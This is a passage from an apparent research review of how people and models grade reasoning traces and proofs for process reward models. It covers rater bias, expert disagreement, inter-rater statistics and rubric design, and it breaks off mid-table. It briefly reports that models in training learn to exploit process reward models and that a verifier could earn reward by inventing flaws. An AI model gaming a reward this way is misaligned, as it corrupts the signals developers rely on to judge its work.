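The main reason to show raters the answer is that they make mistakes too. A rater who misreads a problem could mark down every correct solution to it, and Lightman and colleagues included the answer partly to prevent this. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports a similar benefit for language models acting as judges. Given a reference answer, they could grade answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. The models it tested are now old, but people still check solutions this way. For *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a human inspector consulted the correct answer while checking solutions in which a GPT model had found no mistakes.

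A right answer is also evidence of good reasoning. Bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong number, so a rater who can't follow a step will often be right to trust a solution that reaches the correct answer. But the developer already has this information, because a program can easily compare the solution's answer with the known one.

Suppose 100 of 200 solutions have right answers, and 20 of those 100 contain a trace error. A rater who passes every solution with a right answer and fails the rest gives the correct verdict on 180 solutions (90%) without reading any of the reasoning. That rater finds none of the trace errors, so the labels add nothing to outcome supervision. Showing raters the answer could therefore make their labels more accurate overall but less useful for finding trace errors, which is where the developer needs them most.

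A rater who knows the answer might also think a step is obvious when the solution hasn't explained it. Baron and Hershey describe a similar effect, hindsight bias, from earlier work by Fischhoff (1975), in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely it would have seemed to others.

A full reference solution helps raters more than the answer alone, but it can make an unusual, sound approach look wrong, so Lightman and colleagues didn't give raters one. Uesato and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they asked raters to correct mistaken steps. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even though the model's earlier steps followed a different, valid approach. They list this among their less carefully checked observations, and it is about raters' corrections rather than their labels.

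We can't tell from the psychology experiments how large these effects are in labelling. Two experiments with AI output give some indirect evidence about how easily a judge defers to a stated result. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) had language models judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks, then added a cue that contradicted the judge's verdict. On four of five sets of tasks, false cues that the agent had done badly had the larger effect, overturning 28% to 61% of correct verdicts, compared with 5% to 34% for false cues that it had done well. On the fifth set, the figures were 21% and 36%.

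These judges were models, and people may react differently. The cues were also false, while an answer key is usually right. Still, the results are a reason to test for both kinds of error rather than assume knowing the answer only makes judges lenient.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged how likely a language model's guess was to be correct. Some also saw arguments written by the model for each of the two possible answers. Those people raised their odds for the guess by a factor of about 3 on average, compared with about 5 for the others, and were more accurate when the guess was wrong. The experiment didn't vary whether people knew the right answer, but it suggests that seeing a case for the other side can make people less swayed by a stated conclusion.

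### Separating the two judgements

The simplest way to keep the answer from influencing a rater's label is to hide it. For *Thinking Inertia* (2026), five people classified text that models had written before their answers. They saw the question and this text, but not the final answer or whether it was correct. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) also withheld correctness from six volunteers who looked for changes of strategy in mathematical traces. Both studies show that this kind of blinding is practical, although neither group had to judge whether the reasoning was sound, which is harder.

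Hiding the answer from raters works better on hard problems than on easy ones, because raters can solve the easy ones themselves. But hard problems are also where raters most need help.

A developer could get some of both benefits by having raters label each step before the next one appears, then showing them the answer and letting them revise. Keeping both sets of labels would show what raters changed after seeing the answer. Raters who correct a misreading can usually say what they misread, but a rater whose only reason for withdrawing an objection is that the answer is right has probably been biased by knowing it.

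The order in which people read an argument may itself affect how they judge it. *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* reports that, in the 1983 experiments, belief had more influence on people who turned to the conclusion first, while those who began with the premises reasoned better. This is only a correlation, and people who start with the premises may be more careful anyway.

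Raters can also be asked only whether a reason, if true, would support its answer. In *Jev-ToM* (2026), a study of questions about what characters in stories think, raters first answered each question themselves and noted their evidence. They then judged proposed reasons this way, without seeing the official answers. Of the 90 questions that three people judged, all three accepted the official answer and reason on 75, but on 30 at least one of them also accepted a different pairing. If they had seen the official answers, they might have missed some of these alternatives.

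Researchers could measure the effect of showing raters the answer by adapting the design of Evans and colleagues. Each problem would have a standard solution, a sound but unusual one, and one with a planted error, all ending in the same right answer. Some raters would see the answer key and others would not. Raters with the key will miss more of the planted errors if it leads them to excuse bad steps, and will wrongly report fewer errors in the sound solutions if it corrects their misunderstandings. A third group could be given a reference solution to test whether seeing it leads raters to reject the unusual approach.

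## Whether experts judge reasoning more reliably

Many of the raters in these experiments were students or crowd workers, and experts might do better. Mathematics is a good test of this because mathematicians regularly check proofs and are supposed to share a strict standard. They catch errors that novices miss, but they also disagree with each other, sometimes because one of them has overlooked something and sometimes because they expect different things of a proof.

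### Mathematicians and students on the same proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012), 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students judged whether six short proofs were valid, with no time limit. Four were attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. Three of the six had clear mistakes, but Inglis and Alcock considered the validity of the other three debatable, so they did not mark anyone's verdicts as right or wrong.

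| Proof | What it does | Mathematicians accepting (of 12) | Students accepting (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clear mistake | Concludes that 3n(n + 2) + 1 is divisible by 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 4, clear mistake | Assumes that n = 3m, which is what it has to prove | 0 | 11 |
| 6, clear mistake | Relies on a false claim about prime factors | 0 | 8 |
| 2, debatable | Works through both cases in which n is not divisible by 3 | 7 | 11 |
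| 3, debatable | Goes straight from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n" | 5 | 4 |
| 5, debatable | Finds the integral of 1/x by taking a limit | 6 | 11 |

Expertise makes a very large difference in spotting obvious errors. The students accepted 52% of the clearly flawed proofs, about the rate expected from guessing, while the mathematicians accepted none. Proof 4, like the syllogisms about cigarettes, is a bad argument for a true conclusion, and 11 of the 18 students accepted it.

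The mathematicians were unanimous on the three flawed proofs but almost evenly split on the three debatable ones. On those, two mathematicians picked at random would agree only about 46% of the time, which is no better than flipping coins. Over all six proofs, a multi-rater version of kappa, calculated from the counts in the table, is 0.29 for the mathematicians and 0.02 for the students. These kappas are based on only six proofs, half of which are unusually contentious.

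Weber (2008) had earlier given the first four proofs to eight mathematicians. Inglis and Alcock report that the mathematicians were unanimous on two of the proofs and that only one or two dissented on each of the others. The even splits in the later study may therefore partly reflect which 12 people took part.

Inglis and Alcock also tracked the readers' eyes. The two groups took about the same time, but the students spent 55% of it on formulas and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In Proof 6, they did this especially where the step from one line to the next needed a reason. They seem to have been looking for unstated reasons, as a rater must to judge whether a step follows.

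Experts may not be able to describe how they judge reasoning. Mathematicians in Weber's study said they skim a proof for its structure before checking the details. The mathematicians in the eye-tracking study didn't look at the last line until about halfway through their reading time, so they can't have skimmed the whole proof first. These proofs were short, and people may read a research paper differently.

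### Overlooked errors and different standards

Some of the mathematicians explained why they had rejected a debatable proof. One thought that Proof 2 had most of the right parts but in the wrong order. Another worried that Proof 5 relied on a lot of unstated calculus. In Proof 3, the contested step is true, but it is the theorem itself. A reader can accept that proof only if they let the student assume the standard fact that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors.

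Inglis and Alcock saw two possible explanations for such splits. Some mathematicians may have missed a problem that others spotted, in which case they should change their minds once someone points it out. Or they may all have noticed the problem but disagreed about whether it mattered.

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in which 109 research mathematicians judged whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid. They disagreed substantially. Those who accepted the proof were less confident than those who rejected it, yet usually kept their verdict after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof.

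Some people may have stuck to their verdict out of stubbornness, but unsure people should have been the easiest to persuade. The difference between pure and applied mathematicians also fits the second explanation better, unless applied mathematicians are simply worse at spotting this kind of problem. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. The philosopher Giaquinto (2016) argues in *Mathematical proof* that the data don't support so strong a conclusion. Disagreement about one proof doesn't show that mathematicians disagree about most proofs.

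Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. They also knew that colleagues might not share their view of the unusual arguments. Agreement among mathematicians therefore seems to depend on how settled the standards are for the kind of argument being judged.

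Agreement about other qualities of a proof varies even more. *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein) found widespread disagreement among mathematicians about the beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness of one proof. *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) found extremely high agreement among 38 mathematicians on how well several proofs of the same proposition explained it. The method may be one reason for the difference, since the second study had mathematicians compare proofs with one another. Such studies also combine many comparisons into one ranking, which can be stable even when individual judges often disagree.

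Irrelevant information can influence experts too. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated arguments supposedly written by colleagues or by undergraduates, and their verdicts on identical arguments depended on the stated author. This could be reasonable when an argument has a gap, because a colleague can probably fill it and a student might not be able to. Raters evaluating a language model's argument would have to decide whether to assume the model could fill the gap.

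Journals have the same problems with professional referees. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, based on 95 interviews with journal editors, reports that mathematicians value peer review but don't think it guarantees correctness. Referees sometimes disagree about whether an argument is a proof.

### Experts grading proofs by AI models

The largest test of experts on model reasoning is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), in which 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Every judge had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. The judges marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. They could consult an official solution if there was one.

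The judges also had detailed rules, which they helped write. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least five of seven points in ordinary grading, so a small slip or an easily fixed missing case was acceptable. The rules did not allow skipping long algebra or calling a step trivial when the reason wasn't immediately obvious. A proof could cite any theorem with a Wikipedia article. Rules like these settle in advance the kind of dispute the mathematicians had over Proof 3.

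Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues used this to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², so p ≈ 0.05

Applying the same formula to the 87% agreement on arithmetic traces with right answers gives an error rate of about 7%, so the olympiad judges were about as accurate on competition proofs as screened raters were on primary-school problems.

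The two groups look much further apart by kappa. Judges accepted 43% of the proofs in the corpus, which implies a kappa of about 0.80 if the twice-graded proofs were typical. The kappa for the arithmetic traces was 0.34. But much of that gap arises because mistakes were rare in the arithmetic traces. If judges with a 5% error rate flagged only 11% of the traces they graded, as the arithmetic raters did, their kappa would be about 0.5.

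A 5% error rate also understates the risk in accepting a proof. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they found that most came from an error one judge had overlooked. Suppose that all of them did. With F as the share of proofs that are really flawed and m as the chance that a judge misses the flaw, the judges' 57% rejection rate and 9.6% disagreement rate give

F × (1 − m) = 0.57 and 2 × F × m × (1 − m) = 0.096

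The solution is m ≈ 0.084 and F ≈ 0.62, so each judge would miss about 8% of the flawed proofs, and about 12% of the proofs that a single judge accepted would be flawed. The second figure would be about 7% if judges were equally likely to err on sound and flawed proofs. Both estimates assume that two judges don't tend to overlook the same errors, so the true share could be higher than either.

That assumption is doubtful for proofs with subtle gaps. For much of the project, judges also saw a list of possible problems written by the model o4-mini. They said the list helped them find errors, and their verdicts matched o4-mini's about as often after the list was introduced as before. This is some evidence that the list didn't bias their verdicts overall, but two judges reading the same list could still find the same errors and miss the same ones. Judges could also decline to grade a proof that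 was too convoluted, which would have removed some of the hardest cases.

The judges' verdicts still showed large differences between models that final answers did not show. On one set of problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about equally well by final answer, but requiring a correct proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The judges didn't see which model had written a proof, and a 5% error rate is far too small to explain that gap unless they were systematically harsher on o3's writing style.

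### From expert scores to a reward

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used expert scores to train a model to write proofs. Mathematical experts gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound but it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal error or critical gap. A second model, the verifier, then learned to write a critique of a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward for the prediction was

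1 − |predicted score − expert score|

If an expert misses a fatal gap and scores the proof 1, a verifier gets full marks for also missing the gap and none for finding it and scoring the proof 0.

Shao and colleagues describe another weakness in the formula. A verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing flaws that aren't there. So they had experts grade the verifier's critiques on the same three-point scale, trained another model to predict these grades, and multiplied the original reward by its prediction. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the 0.96 may be too high.

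Judges can also reach the correct verdict on a proof for the wrong reason. *The Open Proof Corpus* counted two judges as agreeing if both marked a proof incorrect, even if they objected to different steps and one of the objections was mistaken. Agreement on which step was wrong would probably have been lower than the 90.4% agreement on verdicts. A developer who wants each step labeled needs more than a correct verdict on the whole proof.

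### Averaging several raters

When one expert is too unreliable, the usual solution is to average several experts' scores. Suppose that 40% of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences in quality and 60% from raters' errors. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.4. If four raters make independent errors, averaging their ratings cuts the error part to a quarter, from 60 to 15, and raises the reliability to 40 / (40 + 15), or about 0.73.

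This is an example of the Spearman-Brown formula. If r is the reliability of one rater and k the number of raters, the reliability of their average is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The gains shrink as raters are added. Starting from 0.4, it takes six raters to reach 0.8 and 14 to reach 0.9.

The table shows how many raters would be needed for their average rating to have a reliability of 0.8, based on applying the formula to agreement figures from several fields. The results are approximate because the calculation uses kappa or alpha as the reliability of one rater, and they also depend on how common each verdict was.

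| Raters and task | Agreement | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad judges: is an AI proof correct? | 0.80 | 1 |
| Physicians: is a step in a medical trace wrong? (planted errors) | 0.69 | 2 |
| REVEAL raters: does an inference follow? | 0.46 | 5 |
| *DDX-TRACE* raters: is a diagnostic step essential, optional or unnecessary? | 0.36 | 8 |
| Screened raters: is an arithmetic trace with a right answer sound? | 0.34 | 8 |
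| Mathematicians: is a short proof valid? (half of them debatable) | 0.29 | 10 |
| Raters of human-rights reasoning: how thorough is a step, from 1 to 5? | 0.09 | 41 |

Mathematical experts appear both at the top of this table and near the bottom, so expertise alone can't explain the order. The olympiad judges had shared rules, official solutions and many proofs that had plainly failed. The 12 mathematicians had to decide for themselves what "valid" meant, and several of the proofs they judged were borderline. In medicine too, agreement was higher on whether a step was wrong than on whether it was needed.

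Expertise seems to matter most when a task has a right answer that novices can't find. It is harder to tell how much training on the criteria helps. Among the olympiad judges, who had refined their rules in a pilot phase, most remaining disagreements came from oversights that clearer rules couldn't have prevented. The rules may have already resolved most differences in standards, or the judges may have had similar standards from the start. A direct test would train some experts on the rules, leave others untrained and compare their verdicts on the same proofs.

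### When averaging is the wrong remedy

The Spearman-Brown formula treats every disagreement as random error around a true score. It can't correct a bias that all the raters share, and it wrongly counts disagreements about standards as error. Six of the 12 mathematicians accepted Proof 5. Asking a hundred more would give a more precise estimate of the share who accept it, without better establishing whether the proof is valid. The average would also depend on whom the developer hired, since applied mathematicians would probably be more lenient than pure mathematicians. When raters disagree about standards, the developer has to choose one and tell them what it is.

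Averaging also loses information when judges disagree because some of them overlooked an error. If one of three judges finds a real gap in a proof, the other two outvote the one who was right. *ProcessBench* accepted a verdict once three raters had given it, and this procedure can fail in the same way. If each judge independently misses 8.4% of flawed proofs, at least two of the three would miss the flaw in about 2% of them, but all three would miss it in only about 0.06%.

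The alternative is to let a single objection be enough to reject a proof, once someone has checked the objection. Shao and colleagues observed that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, and they relied on this when they replaced their experts with automatic labels in the last two rounds of training. They generated many critiques of each proof, checked the objections, and gave the proof the lowest score that any critique had assigned if enough of the critiques assigning that score were valid. The same rule could work for human raters, but without the check, the strictest or most careless objector would decide every case.

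### The price of expert time

Expert labels are expensive mainly because the reading takes a long time. The mathematicians in the eye-tracking study needed about two minutes for each short proof, but each *Hard2Verify* solution took about two and a half hours. Dekoninck and colleagues chose a faster procedure because their judges could not reasonably spend hours on every problem. The 13 judges made about 5,600 gradings over four weeks, or roughly 15 per judge per day if they worked every day.

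At that pace, regrading all the proofs that had been graded only once would have taken the same team more than three extra weeks. It would be less work to give a second judge only the proofs that the first had accepted, because the overlooked errors are in those. This would have added a little over 40% to the number of gradings needed to read every proof once, rather than doubling it. If each judge independently misses 8.4% of flawed proofs, the second reading would lower the share of flawed proofs among those accepted from about 12% to about 1%. The reduction would be smaller if some errors are hard for every judge to see. A developer could estimate how common such errors are by planting known errors of the same kind among the accepted proofs.

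## Whether good reasoning can be defined well enough to label

Once a developer has picked a standard for raters, it is easy to make mistakes in writing it down. In the paper that introduced PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues define a "neutral" step in two different ways. In the main text, a neutral step is an ambiguous one, such as a step that is subtly misleading or one that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, but doesn't bring the solution any closer. The definition of a positive step also differs, since the main text only requires it to be correct and reasonable, while the appendix also requires it to make progress.

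One of the solutions they print shows the difference. The problem is to find an odd number t between 0 and 23 for which t × (t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The model works out that (t + 1)² must leave a remainder of 2, then guesses values for t + 1. It tries 3, which fails because its square is 9, and then 5, which works because 25 leaves a remainder of 2. From there it reaches the answer, 17. The table shows how the failed guess and three invented steps would be labeled under each definition.

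| Step | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| The failed guess, t + 1 = 3 | Positive | Neutral, unless ruling out one number is progress |
| A true remark that adds nothing | Positive | Neutral |
| A true but subtly misleading remark | Neutral | Negative, if the rater thinks it inappropriate |
| A correct result that rests on a page of unexplained algebra | Positive, if the rater thinks it reasonable | Negative |

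The change from neutral to negative has the largest consequences, because labelling stops at the first negative step.

The raters may never have faced this contradiction, because they had a separate, fuller set of instructions that the main text may summarise loosely. But whoever trains on the labels still has to decide what neutral means, and Lightman and colleagues allowed the label so that they could put off that decision. Their PRM picked a right answer to 78.2% of the 500 test problems when they counted neutral steps as good and 77.4% when they counted them as bad, a difference of four problems. With the minimum rule instead of the product, counting neutral steps as bad was slightly better, 77.8% against 77.6%.

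The definition therefore hardly affected the number of right answers. It mattered more in the first phase of the project, when raters extended solutions one step at a time. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were each reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress".

### What good reasoning includes

People want more from reasoning than correctness and progress. The table lists six qualities they commonly want and what a rater would need to judge each.

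| Property | What the rater has to read | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | The step and the earlier lines it uses | Seldom, though some steps rely on a theorem or a specialist rule |
| True premises | The step | Yes, unless the question supplies the facts |
| Relevance | The step and the question, or the whole trace, depending on the definition | Seldom |
| Progress | The whole trace | Often, because an unfinished approach may still work |
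| Weighing of alternatives | The whole trace | Yes, to know which alternatives are missing |
| Calibrated confidence | Many traces | Yes, to know which claims turned out to be true |

Only validity and truth are well suited to labeling step by step, and even for these, the REVEAL raters often disagreed about what counts as common knowledge. The other four properties depend on text that a rater may not have read yet, or on facts that aren't in the trace.

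Researchers also use the same word for different properties. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025), for which experts labelled steps in mathematical solutions, defines a step as relevant if it is grounded in the question. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines a step as relevant if a later step uses its conclusion. The failed guess t + 1 = 3 is relevant by the first definition but not by the second, because no later step uses it. Two careful raters could therefore disagree about it only because they were using different definitions.

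*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* also checks whether each step applies a single, minimal rule of inference. This criterion defines how big a step should be, but most steps in an ordinary human argument would fail it.

Some definitions of good reasoning depend on the final answer. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) lists four criteria that it credits to Lee and Hockenmaier: a step should fit the facts in the question, contain no errors, use only what earlier steps have supplied, and contribute to the correct final answer. A rater can't apply the last criterion without knowing the correct answer. A sound step would also fail it if a later mistake led to a wrong answer.

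Calibrated confidence is the hardest of the six to label. A model that gives 80% confidence to a false claim isn't necessarily miscalibrated, because one in five such claims should be false. A rater can object to "certainly" where the evidence is weak, but it takes a large set of claims to check whether those given 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, automatically score whole traces for confidence, relevance and coherence. They measure confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own words, which is not the same as calibration. To test the scores, they had a small Llama model write several traces for each question and picked the one with the highest score. Picking at random gave a right answer 67.2% of the time, picking by confidence 65.4%, and picking by coherence 78.6%. Combining all three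 scores also gave 78.6%.

The coherence score came from a general-purpose reward model that rates text quality. The score may reflect accuracy, helpfulness or style as well as coherence, so the result doesn't show that coherence in the ordinary sense is what matters.

### Corrections, detours and omissions

Suppose a trace concludes that the answer is 12, checks it, finds that it fails, and then proves that the answer is 14. The step that concludes 12 is false, so a rater who stops at the first mistake never reaches the proof. If a PRM gives that step 0.05 and the trace's score is the product of its step scores, the trace can't score above 0.05, however good the other steps are. Yet most people would think better of a trace that checks its guesses than of one that happens to guess right.

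A detour can be just as hard to label. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model of that name, prints part of a trace in which a model has to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x for x. The model squares twice and gets

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and returns to the original equation. Its algebra up to that point is correct, but was it making progress? A rater who sees an equation with x⁴ in it might well say no. But the equation is only quadratic in a, and it factorises as

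(x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0

which leaves two easy equations. A rater who spots this would call the step excellent. The label depends on how much the rater knows about a solution that the model hasn't written.

When reasoning leaves out a consideration, raters have no step to label. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, describes a trace in which Gemini 2.5 Flash discusses whether to use AI for mental-health support without considering the patients. Every sentence in such a trace could be true and relevant. The *Hard2Verify* raters handled missing cases in proofs by marking the last step, but an argument about mental health has no agreed list of cases it must cover.

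Wang and colleagues argue that process reward models (PRMs) miss errors that lie between steps when each step is correct by itself. A PRM scores each step with the earlier steps as input, so it could in principle detect a contradiction. But it can learn to do so only if the raters' instructions say which of the two conflicting steps to mark as wrong.

### The case against step labels

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) while developing R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. Third, models in training learn to exploit a PRM, and repeatedly retraining it takes extra resources.

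For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek instead rewarded correct answers and a required format, not the content of the reasoning trace. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. A year later, *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still described process reward model (PRM) scores as "often noisy and difficult to evaluate".

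This is strong evidence that a developer can get right answers without defining good reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the definition is unnecessary. Guo and colleagues tested R1 and a similar model on problems where both scored well when judged only on final answers, and found that only about half of the right answers had a sound argument behind them. *DeepSeek-R1*'s passage on PRMs gives no figures, and the paper warns against concluding from its failed attempts that PRMs can't work. It also reports that PRMs are good at choosing among finished answers.

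DeepSeek's own method also needs an answer that a program can check. For general requests, the company trained a helpfulness reward model that scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. A separate safety model checked the reasoning trace too, but only for harmful content. So nothing in the training evaluated whether an argument about a moral or political question was good. Step labels are hardest to define for these questions, and there is no answer key to use instead.

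The objection about step size is fairly easy to answer, because raters can judge the whole trace instead of dividing it into steps. The objection about correctness is harder to answer, because they would still have to know what to look for.

### Writing and weighting criteria

A rubric lists what the rater should look for. For *MoReBench*, 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and each criterion has to be objective, specific to the dilemma and about one thing only. An invented example for the meal is "recognises that the friend meant the meal as a kindness".

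The writer gives each criterion a weight from +1 (slightly important) to +3 (critically important), or from −1 to −3 if a good trace should avoid it. A second expert then reviews the list and can add or change criteria. A trace gets the top score if it meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one, and the bottom score if it does the reverse. Ignoring the minus signs, this amounts to

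score = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each, instead gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of them. This makes sense if a doctor's advice is useless until it covers the essentials, but an answer that meets nine criteria scores the same as one that meets none.

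About 39% of the *MoReBench* criteria assess whether the trace identifies the relevant considerations, 24% whether it weighs them logically, and 13% whether the reasoning is clear. The remaining 24% assess whether the advice itself is helpful and harmless. Models satisfied more than three-quarters of the harmlessness criteria but fewer than half of those for logical weighing, so safe advice can raise a model's total score even when its reasoning is weak.

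To measure how accurately language models apply the criteria, the researchers needed human verdicts for comparison. Two experts read a response from each of three models to 100 of the dilemmas and independently judged whether each response met each criterion. Their kappa of 0.75 was far higher than the 0.34 for arithmetic traces with right answers, although moral questions are supposed to be harder to judge. The experts only had to agree on whether a response contained certain things, not on what the user should do or whether the response was good overall.

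### Physicians and the HealthBench criteria

Physicians agree less on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, typically 11 per conversation. Each criterion states one expectation and carries positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The criteria apply to the model's reply to the user, not its reasoning trace, but raters of either must decide whether a text meets a written standard.

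In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts on 34 criteria that HealthBench reuses across many conversations. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.37. In HealthBench's own evaluation, as Borgohain and Mariathas report it, agreement between physicians was 55% to 75%, presumably on a different measure.

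Differences in physicians' leniency explain little of their disagreement, accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounts for 15.8% of the variation. The other 81.8% combines real differences between the models' answers with physicians' disagreement about those answers, so it doesn't measure how subjective medicine is.

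Missing information seems to contribute more to disagreement among physicians than medical controversy does. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a disagreement rate of 15% to 31%. When the medical question had no settled answer, physicians disagreed no more than usual. They can apparently agree on how a model should handle an open question, which is encouraging for rating reasoning on contested subjects. But missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

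The moral philosophers agreed much more than the physicians, probably in part because their criteria were written for a single dilemma, while the 34 medical criteria have to fit thousands of conversations. Language models classified about 70% of the HealthBench criteria as calling for a value judgement rather than a check of facts or procedure. Physicians disagreed more on those criteria, but the wording of the criteria explained only about 1% of the disagreement, so vagueness can't be the only cause.

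Agreement on whether the criteria themselves are acceptable is a separate matter. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reviewers checked criteria that another physician had already edited. They agreed 93.7% of the time, but kappa was close to zero because they nearly always found no problem.

### Clearer instructions

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) show how much a change in the wording of raters' instructions might achieve. They hired experts at $250 an hour to judge answers to questions about images, with three experts on each answer. For questions in mathematics and specialist subjects, the experts saw only responses with right answers and had to check the reasoning as well. The researchers discarded 40% of these samples because the experts found flaws in the reasoning.

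In early trials, some raters flagged matters that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't make it clear. The researchers then told raters to look for "major errors and omissions". Raters stopped flagging quibbles because errors had to be "major", and the word "omissions" led them to flag faults that some had been letting pass, such as a logical gap in a solution with no false statements. After this change, all three raters agreed 75% of the time on whether an answer was correct, up from 61%.

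When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees. Agreement between two raters therefore rose from 74% (0.61 + 0.39/3) to 83% (0.75 + 0.25/3). This is a large gain for a few lines of text, though some of it may come from practice, since the researchers revised the instructions over several trials and don't report a group that kept the old ones. Raters would also still need an example to decide whether the claim that there are "2 days in a day", from the problem about face masks, is a major error or just clumsy wording.

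### Rubrics drawn from failures

In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) collected examples of bad reasoning rather than asking experts what good reasoning looks like. They gave a language model reasoning traces with wrong answers, along with the correct solutions where available, and had it describe what went wrong. This produced a list of about 250 kinds of error for each subject, including software, mathematics and chemical engineering. Each entry has a short description, a keyword and advice on how to recognise the error. A second model looks up the entries whose keywords fit a new trace and rejects the trace if it finds any of those errors.

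The method handles corrected guesses and detours by having a model summarise the trace before it looks for errors. The summary leaves out any approach that didn't influence the final answer, so a trace that tries 12, rejects it and proves 14 would pass. However, nobody judges the search itself, and the summary could hide a gap in the original argument.

With the rubric, the judging model recognised more of the traces with wrong answers, and its overall accuracy improved by up to 11.6%. It also rejected some traces with right answers, which Weir and colleagues attribute partly to errors that did not affect the answer. They consider these rejections a drawback, because their rubric is supposed to include only errors that are likely to spoil the answer. But if the goal is to reward sound reasoning, some of the rejections may have been correct.

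This definition of bad reasoning therefore depends on outcomes. It can reveal kinds of error that no expert thought to list, but a bad habit that usually leads to the right answer would rarely get into the rubric. No human raters applied the rubric, so the study doesn't show whether 250 specific warnings would help raters or overwhelm them.

### One argument, scored twice

An invented example shows what a rubric changes for two human raters. A model has to decide whether a city should make its buses free, and it argues as follows:

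1. Fares bring in €20 million a year and the city had a surplus of €25 million last year, so it can afford to lose them.
2. A nearby town made its buses free, and ridership rose by 30%.
3. Free buses would therefore raise ridership by about 30% here too.
4. More people on buses means fewer people in cars, so traffic would fall.
5. Free buses are affordable and would cut traffic, so the city should introduce them.

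Both raters first give the model's argument an overall mark out of 10. Rater A gives it 8 because he or she likes the figures and the clear structure. Rater B gives it 4, because one year's surplus can't pay for a recurring annual cost and because the argument leaves out what else €20 million could buy. Both then score the same argument with a rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
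| Compares the lost fares with money the city has | +2 | Met | Met |
| Gives evidence that free fares raise ridership | +2 | Met | Met |
| Explains why another town's result should hold here | +2 | Not met | Not met |
| Addresses whether new riders would otherwise have driven | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Compares free fares with another use of the money | +3 | Not met | Not met |
| Recommends something illegal | −2 | Avoided | Avoided |

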